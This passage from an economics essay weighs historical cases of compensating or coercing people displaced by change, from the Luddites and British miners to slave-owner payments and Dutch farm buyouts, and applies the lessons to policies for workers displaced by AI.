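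Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing local projects such as roads and wells. Some villages, picked at random, chose by direct vote, and the rest chose at meetings attended mostly by local leaders. Voting made villagers much more satisfied, even though it led to broadly similar projects. But the villagers were choosing among benefits, and people voting on whether to lose their jobs may care far more about the result than about having been asked.

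A consultation can also make things worse if officials have already decided. If a town invites comments on a data centre after signing the contract, residents spend their time on a decision they can't change.

### Acknowledgement, replacement work and control over pace

There is little direct evidence on whether acknowledging a loss makes people more willing to accept new technology. The nearest tests come from medicine. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began to admit errors, apologise and offer compensation where they were at fault. Lawsuits later fell from about 2.1 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits, but the study had no comparison hospitals and could not separate the effect of the apologies from that of the money. In 2019 Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi found that state laws protecting doctors who apologise had not generally reduced lawsuits, perhaps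 because an apology sometimes alerts a patient to a mistake. A company replacing staff with software could at least say so openly, at little expense, instead of calling the cuts a reorganisation, but it is unknown whether this would reduce anger.

The evidence on replacement work is much better. Reshmaan Hussam and three other economists randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to paid work, the same value in cash, or a comparison group. Work improved their mental well-being substantially more than cash did. Two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working temporarily without pay, which is more convincing than a hypothetical answer in a survey. But the refugees had almost nothing else to do, so the work was probably worth more to them than to a laid-off accountant with savings and friends. The experiment also measured well-being, and people who feel better may still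 vote against the change that eliminated their old jobs.

The kind of work may matter too. A public job that uses some of an illustrator's skills, such as designing signs for a hospital, may restore more of what she lost than a better-paid warehouse job. The refugee experiment did not test this, because it did not compare different kinds of jobs.

Control over pace is the least tested of these remedies. In March 2026 the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, unanimously approved a 180-day pause on applications for new large data centres so that it could set conditions with public input. A pause gives residents who want time what they asked for, and it costs the city little, but it may not make them more willing to accept a data centre afterwards. Miklian found that projects were less likely to reach construction in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement.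 Those counties may have been more hostile from the start, but a developer who agrees to wait still can't assume it will get a permit.

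## What enforcement by force costs, and when it remains necessary

Some people will still refuse a change after a government has offered them money, work and a say in the decision. The government can then give up or impose the change. Using force may save the cost of compensation, but taxpayers have to pay for police, soldiers and prisons, and the people coerced suffer losses that don't appear in any budget.

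### Machine breaking in England

In March 1811 stocking makers near Nottingham began smashing a new wide knitting frame that employers used to make cheap stockings. The Luddites, as they were known, claimed to follow a "General Ludd", and their attacks soon spread to the woollen mills of Yorkshire and the cotton mills around Manchester. Nobody had offered them compensation, although some of them seem to have been willing to stop in return for money. A letter quoted by Randall in *Engines of Mischief* threatens to burn workshops unless the people who work the machines get better pay.

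The government eventually sent about 13,000 troops, according to EBSCO. Parliament made machine breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813 (The National Archives' *Record revealed*). The main wave of attacks had already subsided by December 1812, so the hangings can't have ended it. EBSCO attributes the decline to both the earlier suppression and an improving economy.

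The unrest of 1830 was larger, and there is better evidence on its causes. Farm labourers in southern and eastern England, in the name of a fictional "Captain Swing", burned barns, attacked officials and broke threshing machines. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without.

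Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on rioting. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict where farmers would adopt them. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines but had been no more riotous before 1830. Using only the differences in machine numbers that soil explains, they estimated that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

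That number is too high to take literally. The study found roughly 600 machines, so the estimate would imply about 3,900 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. Each recorded machine probably stands for several that no newspaper mentioned. The finding that machines caused unrest is more reliable than the exact size of the effect.

The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns. Caprettini and Voth treat this as suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes. But it makes sense that labourers who could walk to a factory job had less reason to riot.

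The army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of them and transported almost 500 people to Australia. It is less clear that force secured the change. An earlier version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted, which would mean that the labourers delayed the machines despite the punishments. The published article leaves this claim out, so it needs some caution.

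### The British miners' strike

Unlike the Luddites and the Swing rioters, British coal miners were offered compensation. In March 1984 the state-owned National Coal Board planned to close Cortonwood colliery in Yorkshire and 20 other pits, which would eliminate 20,000 jobs. It offered £1,000 for each year of service, even to men under 50, so a miner with 30 years of service could leave with £30,000, more than three years' wages. Most of the country's miners still went on strike, for up to a year.

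The union had opposed redundancy payments before the strike. Mining Heritage's *Split over Pay-offs* shows a poster from the union's August 1983 campaign against redundancy. Union activists argued that a miner who took the money was selling a job that belonged to the next generation.

Workers could sensibly vote together to reject an offer that each would accept alone. Suppose a pit employs 600 men, and each values his job at £25,000. If the pit closes, each loses another £10,000 because his house is worth less and the shops and the club shut. The board offers each man £30,000 to leave. A man who leaves on his own gains £5,000 and hardly affects whether the pit survives, so he is tempted to go. If all 600 leave, the pit closes and each ends up £5,000 worse off. The offer also does nothing for the shopkeeper, or for the boy who expected to start at the pit next year.

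Events fit both parts of this example. While the union held together, tens of thousands of miners gave up a year's pay to keep pits open. After it lost, the workforce shrank by more than a third in about three years, largely through voluntary redundancy. Many who left may simply have concluded that their pits would close whatever they did.

A larger payment probably would not have settled the dispute. History Today's *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost* explains that the union accepted the closure of exhausted or unsafe pits but opposed closing pits only because they lost money. The board and the government rejected this position. The two sides were arguing about who had the right to decide, and ministers and union leaders remembered that a miners' strike had helped to bring down a Conservative government in 1974.

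Enforcement was expensive. In March 1985 the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, put the strike's final cost to public spending at £2.5 billion (Davis (1985), *Lawson puts the final cost at £2,500m*). Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, had earlier told parliament that the strike had added about £1.5 billion to public borrowing by the start of the year (Hansard's *Coal Industry*). By 2 May the Home Office had made advances on £193.2 million of police spending in England and Wales, and it still had no final total (Hansard (1985)). These figures overlap, so they can't be added together.

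The £2.5 billion cost comes to £125,000 for each of the 20,000 jobs first at risk, about four times what a long-serving miner could collect. But the government was also fighting for the power to close more pits later, and the cost was about £14,000 for each of the roughly 180,000 people then in the industry. A minister who wanted to weaken the union permanently might well have thought this worth paying.

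Miners' families also bore financial costs. The union gave no strike pay, according to *Fill a bag and feed a family*, and strikers could not claim benefits for themselves. The law also cut the benefits their wives and children could claim, nearly always by £16 a week. Saville (1985) calculates that a couple with no other income had £6.45 a week plus child benefit. In the bargaining formula, this raises the cost of fighting and should make people settle sooner, yet many families held out through the winter.

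The police made more than 11,000 arrests during the British miners' strike of 1984–85. Two pickets died, and two strikers killed a taxi driver by dropping a concrete block on his car as he drove a working miner to a pit. Prosecutors charged 95 people after a battle between police and pickets at the Orgreave coking plant, but the cases collapsed because the police evidence was unreliable. Resentment lasted for four decades, and in 2025 the government announced a public inquiry into Orgreave.

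### Paying slave owners

The Luddites and the miners had done nothing wrong by earning a living in trades that others wanted to change. Slave owners also stood to lose from a reform, but their loss was the power to force other people to work. The argument that payment keeps the peace applies to them too, and the British government acted on it by paying them.

Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in August 1833, freeing more than 800,000 people. According to *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022), the owners received £20 million as part of the compromise that secured the law. That was about 40% of a year's government spending (HM Treasury, 2018), or £25 for each person freed. The government borrowed to pay it and later consolidated the loan into other bonds, the last of which it repaid in 2015 (Full Fact, *This is what we know about the government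 loan*).

Fowler (2020) points out in *Britain’s Slave Owner Compensation Loan, reparations and tax havenry* that the enslaved people received nothing. Most of them also had to keep working for their former owners without wages for much of the week, under a system called apprenticeship that lasted until 1838, so their labour was part of what the owners received in exchange for freeing them.

The payment needed to win someone's acceptance of a change depends on their power to obstruct it, so money offered to buy peace can go to people who have done great harm and not to their victims. When Britain abolished slavery, the slave owners, who had allies in Parliament, received £20 million. The enslaved had no vote and received none of the money, even though a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32 had helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last.

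A famous question in economic history is whether the United States could have avoided its Civil War in the same way. Goldin (1973), in *The Economics of Emancipation*, estimated that buying the freedom of everyone enslaved in 1860 would have cost $2.7 billion, or a tax of about 5% of average income if spread over 30 years. Goldin and Lewis (1975), in *The Economic Cost of the American Civil War*, put the war's direct cost at about $6.7 billion in 1860 dollars, counting military spending, destroyed property in the South, and the lost earnings of the dead and wounded. They also reached an estimate of $14.7 billion by comparing what Americans consumed up to 1909 with what they might have consumed if the economy had kept growing at its pre-war rate.

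The comparison understates the case for a buyout in one way. The $2.7 billion would have moved from taxpayers to slave owners, so the country as a whole would still have had it. Most of the war's cost was resources used up or destroyed, and the war killed about 618,000 soldiers.

The larger estimate also includes up to $1.96 billion for work that freed people stopped doing once nobody could force them to, which was plainly a gain for them. Goldin and Lewis note that the lost work need not mean anyone was worse off.

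In 1861 nobody knew these figures, and many on both sides expected a short war. Ransom reports that a buyout spread over 25 years would have tripled federal spending, and that even Northerners who opposed slavery were unwilling to fund one. He also cites Gerald Gunderson's estimate that the war cost roughly as much as a buyout would have.

The most serious objection is that the owners would not have sold. Abraham Lincoln tested this in the slave states that had stayed in the Union. He began with Delaware, which had only 1,798 enslaved people, and drafted a bill that his allies there never introduced because opposition was too strong (Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Compensated Emancipation*). In 1862 he asked Congress to promise federal money to any state that adopted gradual abolition. He calculated in a *Letter to James A. McDougal* that, at $400 a person, compensating owners in Delaware would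 cost less than half a day of the war, and compensating those in all the loyal slave states and the capital would cost less than 87 days.

Congress passed the resolution, but no state accepted the offer (U.S. Capitol Visitor Center). In July Lincoln appealed to the border states' representatives in person. He warned that if the war went on, it would destroy slavery in their states anyway and leave owners with nothing (Lincoln, in *The President to Congressional Representatives from the Border States*). The representatives rejected the plan by 20 to 8, according to Ball (2013).

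The majority explained why in a letter signed by 20 of them (Calvert and Menzies, in *Border State Congressmen to Abraham Lincoln*). They thought the cost too high and objected to "a radical change of our social system". They also doubted that the money would come, because the Senate had overwhelmingly voted down an amendment to set aside even $500,000. They wrote, "We cannot trust any thing to the contingencies of future legislation", and said their states would consider the plan if Congress first put enough money at the president's disposal.

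Prepayment might therefore have won over some of them. That possibility deserves little weight, though, because opposition in Delaware had blocked a plan that covered fewer than 1,800 people. Lincoln's warning proved correct. Delaware and Kentucky still allowed slavery in December 1865, when the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it without paying the owners.

These were the loyal states, and the cotton states had far more to lose. Goldin concedes in her notes that the South could have held out for much more than $2.7 billion. Econlib's *Slavery Compensation and the Limits of Economics* argues that slaveholders wanted domination as well as income, so perhaps no sum would have been enough. The violence that white Southerners later used to restore their control, at some cost to their economy, supports this view.

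If no bargain was available, the choice was between force and continued slavery. According to Chicago Booth Review, the economists Richard Hornbeck and Trevon Logan estimated what slavery cost the enslaved. They multiplied a free farm worker's yearly earnings of $40 by 150 to get $6,000, a rough value for a life, and converted it to $420 a year at 7% interest. Subtracting the $60 a year that owners gained leaves a net loss of $360 per person. For 4 million people, the yearly loss was about 35% of the country's 1860 output, and the gains from ending slavery were substantially larger than the cost of the war. The method in effect treats a year of slavery as a year of life lost, which is disputable. But any calculation that omits the losses of the enslaved will make force look like a worse choice than it was.

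### Holdouts and compulsory purchase

In less extreme cases, governments often make a voluntary offer, set a deadline, and then use compulsory purchase, a legal power to take property at a price that a court can review. The usual justification for the compulsion is the holdout problem.

Suppose a railway needs ten plots, each worth $100,000 to its owner, and the line will be worth $2 million once the builder has all ten. If nine owners sell at that price, the builder has spent $900,000 on land that is of little use without the tenth plot, so the last owner can demand almost $2 million. If the builder pays, it loses nearly $900,000 on the project. Every owner can see the advantage of selling last, so they all wait, and the railway may never get built even though it would be worth twice as much as the land.

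A deadline can reverse this by making owners lose money if they wait. The government might pay $120,000 to owners who sell by June and $110,000 to those who sell by December, then take the remaining plots for $100,000. In the bargaining formula, the threat of compulsion reduces the owner's chance of stopping the project, which lowers the acceptance price.

The threat of enforcement has to be believable, because an owner who expects the government to back down will wait for a better offer. As with New Zealand's gun buyback, high acceptance before the deadline is weak evidence that owners consented.

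Compulsion can also take property from people who value it more than the project is worth. One of the ten owners might be a widow whose house has a market price of $100,000 but who would not willingly sell for less than $1.5 million. The plots are then worth $2.4 million to their owners, which is more than the railway is worth. A court that looks only at market prices will not discover this. Paying somewhat above the market price reduces the injustice. England does this for people who lose their homes, adding 10% up to a cap.

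### Dutch and Danish farms

The Netherlands has tried this sequence with livestock farms. Manure gives off ammonia, a nitrogen compound that damages heaths and bogs. In May 2019 the country's highest administrative court struck down the system that officials had used to approve farms and building projects near protected nature. A member of parliament from D66, a governing party, then called for halving the number of livestock, and in October farmers drove thousands of tractors to The Hague.

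The Dutch government promised about €24 billion for the countryside, but farmers still protested. In June 2022 the government published a map with target nitrogen cuts of up to 95% in some areas. Farmers blocked motorways and supermarket warehouses, and a police officer fired at a tractor driven by a 16-year-old. That November the minister for nitrogen promised around 3,000 of the heaviest polluters a very attractive offer, and said that compulsory purchase could follow if too few accepted. Four months later BBB, a farmers' party founded in 2019, won about 19% of the vote in provincial elections, more than any other party.

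The two main buyout schemes opened in July 2023 with €1.47 billion. Heavy polluters could get 120% of the value that their barns and equipment had lost. They kept their land but could never again do that kind of livestock farming anywhere in the European Union. Well over a thousand farmers applied, though some later withdrew.

A coalition that included BBB took office in July 2024, ruled out forced buyouts and scrapped most of the €24 billion. Farmers who had refused to sell therefore kept their farms, while those who had counted on a better scheme later learned that the money could be withdrawn. In January 2025 a court ordered the state to bring nitrogen below the harmful level on half of the vulnerable nature area by the end of 2030, and the government appealed. BBB fell from seven seats to four in the October 2025 general election. The dispute was still unsettled in February 2026, when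 a minority government led by D66's Rob Jetten took office.

Voluntary buyouts have an advantage over the railway when the state needs any 1,000 farms out of 3,000, because no single farmer can hold out for an inflated price. But nitrogen falls mostly near its source, so protecting a particular bog may depend on buying the two or three farms next to it, and their owners can hold out.

Denmark's government also wanted to change farming, but it bargained first. In June 2024 it reached an agreement with the main farmers' organisation, the largest conservation society, industry, unions and local councils. Livestock farmers will pay a carbon tax from 2030. The headline rate is 300 kroner a tonne, rising to 750 in 2035, but a 60% deduction cuts these to 120 and 300. A fund of about 40 billion kroner will pay for turning farmland into forest and wetland. Parliament approved the plan in November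 2024.

The farmers were bargaining under pressure, because a government-appointed commission had already set out a tax of up to 750 kroner without such a large deduction. The deal involved compulsion from the start, but the farmers' representatives helped set its terms. Some farmers objected, but there were no protests on the scale of those in the Netherlands.

The contrast only weakly favours negotiation. The Danish tax has not begun, and its first-year cost of around 700 kroner (about $100) for a typical dairy cow is mild compared with closing a farm. Dutch ministers also had less time to negotiate, because a court ruling had stalled construction across the country.

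### What the law makes governments pay for

Property owners have the strongest legal protection against a forced change. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The European Convention on Human Rights also protects possessions. The European Court of Human Rights normally expects the state to pay an amount reasonably related to the value of what it takes.

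Governments can take property for quite broad purposes. In 2005 the US Supreme Court allowed New London, Connecticut, to take homes for a private redevelopment that was supposed to bring jobs. The city paid for the houses, but the developer never built the project. More than 40 states responded to the public anger by tightening their laws on such takings.

Rules that only reduce the value of property are harder to challenge. American courts usually weigh the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the nature of the government's action. Owners who lose all economic use of their land have a strong claim, but those who lose half its value often get nothing. Quebec's taxi owners lost their case partly for this reason.

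The law seldom treats a job as property. Suppose a city takes a laundry to build a tunnel. The building's owner receives its market value, perhaps $500,000, and separate laws may cover the cost of moving the machines. The 12 people who worked there have no constitutional claim, even if their combined lost wages exceed the value of the building. Most American employers can dismiss staff at any time for almost any reason, so courts see no right to the job for the state to take. Tenured public employees have more protection, mainly the right to a hearing before dismissal. In Europe, employers often owe workers notice and redundancy pay, but the state that changed the rules does not.

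Legislatures can pay workers anyway, as Spain did when its coal mines closed. The law leaves that choice to politicians, who are more likely to pay workers who can cause trouble.

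## How far the past evidence applies to AI

The payments that seem to have worked best went to small groups whose losses had an obvious cause. Spain knew which mines would close, and New South Wales knew who held every taxi plate. AI may hurt far more people, more quickly, and it will often be unclear whether they lost their jobs because of AI.

### Proving that AI caused a layoff

Suppose an insurer lays off 30 of its 100 claims clerks because it has bought software that does the work of 20 and lost a client whose claims kept the other 10 busy. If the law compensates only people who lost their jobs to AI, an official has to decide which 20 of the 30 qualify. The insurer's explanation won't help much, because the insurer will blame the lost client if the law charges firms for AI layoffs, and the software if investors like to hear about AI.

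*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) warns that it could be especially hard to tell whether AI or something else caused a job loss, because AI affects the whole economy. Even so, new proposals keep including a test of cause. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October with three other Democrats. It would give people who lose their jobs to technological change up to 26 extra weeks of support while they retrain. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes first making existing benefits work for everyone and then adding automatic support. But Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects that the company's plan for "industry-specific displacement" recalls the narrow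 rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favours helping workers who lose a job for any reason.

The best argument for limiting aid to people harmed by AI is that it may reduce resistance more than general benefits do. Approved petitions for trade aid predicted fewer requests for tariffs, while studies of general unemployment benefits have reached conflicting conclusions about their political effects. People on ordinary benefits may not connect the money with AI. But none of these studies compared the two approaches directly. Testing for cause also means turning some applicants away, and Margalit found that job losses from trade cost the president's party more votes where officials had denied aid to a larger share of applicants.

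One compromise is to base eligibility on occupation. Leibenluft suggests that workers in certain high-risk occupations could qualify automatically when they lose their jobs. All 30 clerks would then get help, but a receptionist replaced by the same software might not. Workers would also lobby to get their occupations on the list.

A trigger based on national unemployment avoids judging individual cases. Wyden's bill would extend everyone's benefits to 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. The American labour force is about 170 million, so reaching that level from November's 4.0% would take roughly 7.7 million more unemployed people. In one scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, AI leaves about 3 million people without work, but half of them stop looking, so the unemployment rate rises by only one percentage point. That would leave unemployment far below both Wyden's trigger and the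 10% level that Anthropic proposes for longer benefits. Anthropic also recommends watching other signs, such as wages and the share of people in the labour force.

| Trigger | Example | Who misses out | Who else gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of cause | Trade Adjustment Assistance | People who can't prove why they lost their jobs | Few people |
| Occupation | Leibenluft's high-risk list | People in unlisted occupations | People in listed occupations who lost their jobs for other reasons |
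| National unemployment | Wyden's 52 weeks at 8.5% | People whose benefits run out before the rate gets that high | Anyone unemployed once it does |

### The cost of paying millions of people

Suppose the US government paid each displaced worker $25,000 a year for two years. The table compares the cost with federal spending other than defence and interest, which Dynan and colleagues put at a little over $5 trillion a year. It also shows how much annual revenue AI companies would need for a 3% tax on it, like the one in the token tax bill, to cover the cost.

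| People paid | Total cost | Cost per year | Share of that federal spending | AI revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $50 billion | $25 billion | 0.5% | $0.8 trillion |
| 5 million | $250 billion | $125 billion | 2.5% | $4.2 trillion |
| 20 million | $1 trillion | $500 billion | 10% | $16.7 trillion |

Congress could compensate a million people without much difficulty. It could also afford to compensate five million, but would probably need new taxes or more borrowing. Five million is more than the net 3.5 million jobs that the United States lost to trade between 1991 and 2019, according to an estimate in OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now*. Compensating 20 million people would take about a tenth of the budget outside defence and interest.

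AI companies' current revenue is far too small for a 3% tax to pay for the larger schemes. The 5% stake that OpenAI discussed giving the government, valued at $42.6 billion, would fall just short of covering the first million people. Sanders's proposed $7 trillion fund could pay 14 million people at a time if it distributed 5% a year, but that would leave nothing for the dividend he has promised everyone.

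Governments could not match the generosity of some earlier schemes if AI displaced millions of workers. Spain set aside about €150,000 of regional money for each coal job at stake. At that rate, compensation for 5 million jobs would cost €750 billion. At Germany's rate of about €2 million per job, it would cost €10 trillion. So even where people accepted a generous payment, we can infer little about whether they would accept one that a government could afford to give to millions.

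### Whether agencies could pay in time

Competition from China eliminated at most about 290,000 US manufacturing jobs a year between 2000 and 2007. If AI displaced 5 million people in five years, the yearly rate would be more than three times as high. The trade programme certified about 280,000 workers in 2010, its busiest year after 1980. Germany, by contrast, has given itself until 2038 to close an industry with about 20,000 jobs directly at stake.

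*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes an "alarmed" group who expect AI to perform many work tasks reliably within 5 to 10 years, and a "patient" group who expect it to take longer. The patient group argues that the technology will run into basic limits and that firms will be slow to adopt it. AI has advanced so quickly since the paper came out in April that the argument about limits looks weak. The argument about slow adoption is more plausible, because measured job losses are still small.

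Slow adoption might not spread the layoffs out evenly, though. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. If this is roughly right, most claims from AI layoffs would arrive when benefit offices were already struggling.

New agencies tend to start slowly. Leibenluft reports that a fund for American communities that lost jobs to the North American Free Trade Agreement took more than three years to set its rules and begin paying. Unemployment insurance already exists, and claimants don't have to show that AI caused their job loss, so it is the obvious way to pay people quickly.

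But the system has large gaps. According to Equitable Growth, almost 75% of unemployed people who might have qualified in 2022 did not apply. States normally cap benefits at 12 to 30 weeks, and some replace less than 15% of the average weekly wage. Wyden's bill would create a separate allowance for people unemployment insurance doesn't cover, such as gig workers.

Unemployment insurance grew quickly during the pandemic, and in the spring of 2020 states were paying more than 20 million people at once. But many states' computer systems were too old to recalculate each person's benefit, so Congress added a flat $600 a week, which left many recipients with more than they had earned at work. Some states took months to start paying the emergency extensions. The United States could probably send millions of displaced workers a uniform payment fairly soon, but payments based on each person's loss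 would be much harder to deliver on time unless states modernised their systems first.

### If there are too few jobs to move to

Most past schemes assumed that displaced workers could find other jobs. This has usually been true for the economy as a whole. Tawil notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940. But the people who lost the old jobs often did badly. Dynan and colleagues cite a study which found that, a decade after mechanical switches replaced American telephone operators, many of the operators were in lower-paid occupations or had stopped working. Employment generally recovered in the areas that Chinese imports hit hardest, but almost entirely because new people took the new jobs.

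Some economists expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys, as earlier technologies did. Others fear that it will push people out of paid work altogether. Sperling's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* calls this disagreement one of the most important and uncertain in the AI debate. If jobs became permanently scarce, several familiar tools would lose most of their purpose. When 100 people compete for 60 jobs, retraining 20 of them may change who gets hired, but 40 will still be out of work. Moving grants and help with job searches have the same problem. Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find a new job, and six months of unemployment benefit only postpones the loss. The good results for retraining and wage insurance under the trade programme came from an economy with vacancies, so they may not apply if jobs are scarce.

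Buybacks and severance pay would still compensate people, since neither depends on finding another job. Early retirement would become more useful, because each retirement could free a job for someone else. Dynan and colleagues suggest the government could encourage shorter working weeks and lower the ages for full Social Security pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. It could also hire people, especially to care for children and the elderly. In the 1930s, the Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million people out of a labour force of 50 million. The same share today would be about 10 million, roughly the number who would be out of work in Dynan and colleagues' worst scenario.

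Anthropic expects to phase out some of its recommended tools if work becomes permanently scarce, because they would reinforce the link between having a job and having an income. It also thinks benefits should gradually move towards the same amount for everyone, since paying people for years according to their old salaries is hard to justify. That seems fair, but it would leave people who had high salaries with strong reasons to resist. If everyone received $25,000 a year, a clerk who had earned $35,000 would lose $10,000 and a programmer who had earned $150,000 would lose $125,000. The programmer would probably also have more money to spend on a campaign or a lawsuit.

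Permanent job loss also makes promises of compensation harder to believe. At $25,000 a year, a government can pay a worker two years' support in advance for $50,000. Thirty years' support would come to $750,000, before allowing for interest, and no government could pay that to millions of people at once, so workers would have to trust a long series of future legislatures to keep paying.

### Who can tax the gains

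Even a country with large AI companies may struggle to tax the gains. In their worst scenario, Dynan and colleagues assume that AI makes the economy about 9% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and that all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. They estimate that the federal government would collect only about 15% of this income, compared with an average of 25.9% from the richest fifth of households. In an economy of $30 trillion, 9% is $2.7 trillion. Taxing that at 15% would raise about $400 billion a year, and at 25.9% about $700 billion. Only the higher rate would cover the $500 billion a year needed for 20 million people. But a country that raises taxes on capital when others don't may drive investment abroad.

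Countries without large AI companies can still tax some of the gains. If a German insurer replaces its clerks with American software, Germany can tax the insurer's higher profits. If the insurer instead passes the savings on through lower prices, Germany can tax any extra spending by consumers on other things. A country that sells office work to foreign customers is in a much worse position. Suppose an American bank pays a firm in Manila $15,000 a year for each of 1,000 call-centre agents, then replaces them with American software that costs $5,000 a year per agent. The bank saves $10 million a year and the software company receives $5 million. The Philippines loses $15 million a year in export income, and both gains arise in the United States.

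The Roadmap suggests international tax coordination, and possibly a fund that would pay dividends to people everywhere. The European Union's regional funds show that money can cross borders to help places in decline, but EU members have agreed to share a common budget. Recent experience elsewhere is less encouraging. In 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Many governments would also struggle to distribute any money they received, since only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to figures Anthropic cites.

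### Policies that change as conditions worsen

Because nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate or whether new jobs will replace them, several proposals would start small and expand if conditions worsened. Marinescu would combine insurance for displaced workers with a small "digital dividend" for everyone, paid for by a tax on the digital sector. If jobs became scarce, the government could increase the dividend without building a new payment system. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends frequently collecting data on how firms use AI and researching an assistance programme that could grow with the number of displaced workers.

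Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could either start small programmes now or pass laws that trigger programmes later. Under such a law, the government could, for example, begin buying company shares for the public once capital income exceeded a set percentage of national income. One reason not to wait is that AI's main beneficiaries might become powerful enough to block redistribution. Another is that much of the policy debate about Chinese imports took place only after the damage was entrenched. The main objection is that Congress might spend money on a problem that never arrives. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* predicts uneven effects and recommends targeted measures over sweeping ones.

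Automatic triggers have a poor record in the United States. A 1970 law provides 13 to 20 extra weeks of unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment, but Equitable Growth reports that it has played a very small role because its triggers are badly designed. Congress has had to pass temporary extensions nine times. Those extensions show that Congress does act in recessions, when people in every state are losing jobs. It may be less willing if the losses fall on a few occupations while most voters are doing well.

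### Slowing deployment

Governments could also slow the spread of AI, so that more jobs disappear through retirement and fewer through layoffs. Suppose an occupation employs 1 million people, 5% of the remaining workers retire or leave each year, and AI will eventually replace half the jobs. If the jobs disappear evenly and there is no new hiring, employers will lay off about 412,000 people over two years, or about 112,000 if the change takes ten years. If each layoff costs the worker $50,000, the slower pace prevents $15 billion in losses.

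But slowing the change also delays its benefits. Over the decade, the slower path has 2 million fewer years of automated work, counting the jobs replaced by the end of each year. If AI saves $20,000 a year for each job it replaces, the delay costs $40 billion. Society would do better to let the change happen quickly and use some of the savings to pay the workers. In this example, slowing down is worthwhile only if AI saves less than $7,500 a year per job.

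That result could change if the government doesn't pay the workers or pays them too late, if they lose standing and purpose that money can't replace, or if they fight the change so hard that fast deployment costs more than it saves. Slowing down also gives agencies time to prepare. But an occupation that shrinks through retirement for ten years has few openings for young people, so part of the harm shifts to them.

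Compensation can also become an excuse for not slowing change that is too fast. The United States had special safeguards against a sudden surge of Chinese imports but did not use them. Leibenluft argues that politicians used the existence of trade assistance to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the job losses.

Brookings includes measures to slow the change among its options for protecting workers, alongside financial support. Anthropic says that if unemployment reached about 10%, it would support government rules to manage how quickly firms displace workers, as long as the rules applied to every firm. A firm that held back alone would lose business to its competitors. But 10% is a very high threshold, and millions of people would already have lost their jobs by then.

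A country that slows AI by itself has the same problem as a single firm that does so. It can protect jobs that serve its own residents, such as taxi driving, more easily than jobs that depend on foreign customers. The Philippines could ban AI in its call centres, but an American bank could still cancel its contract with one and use AI at home.
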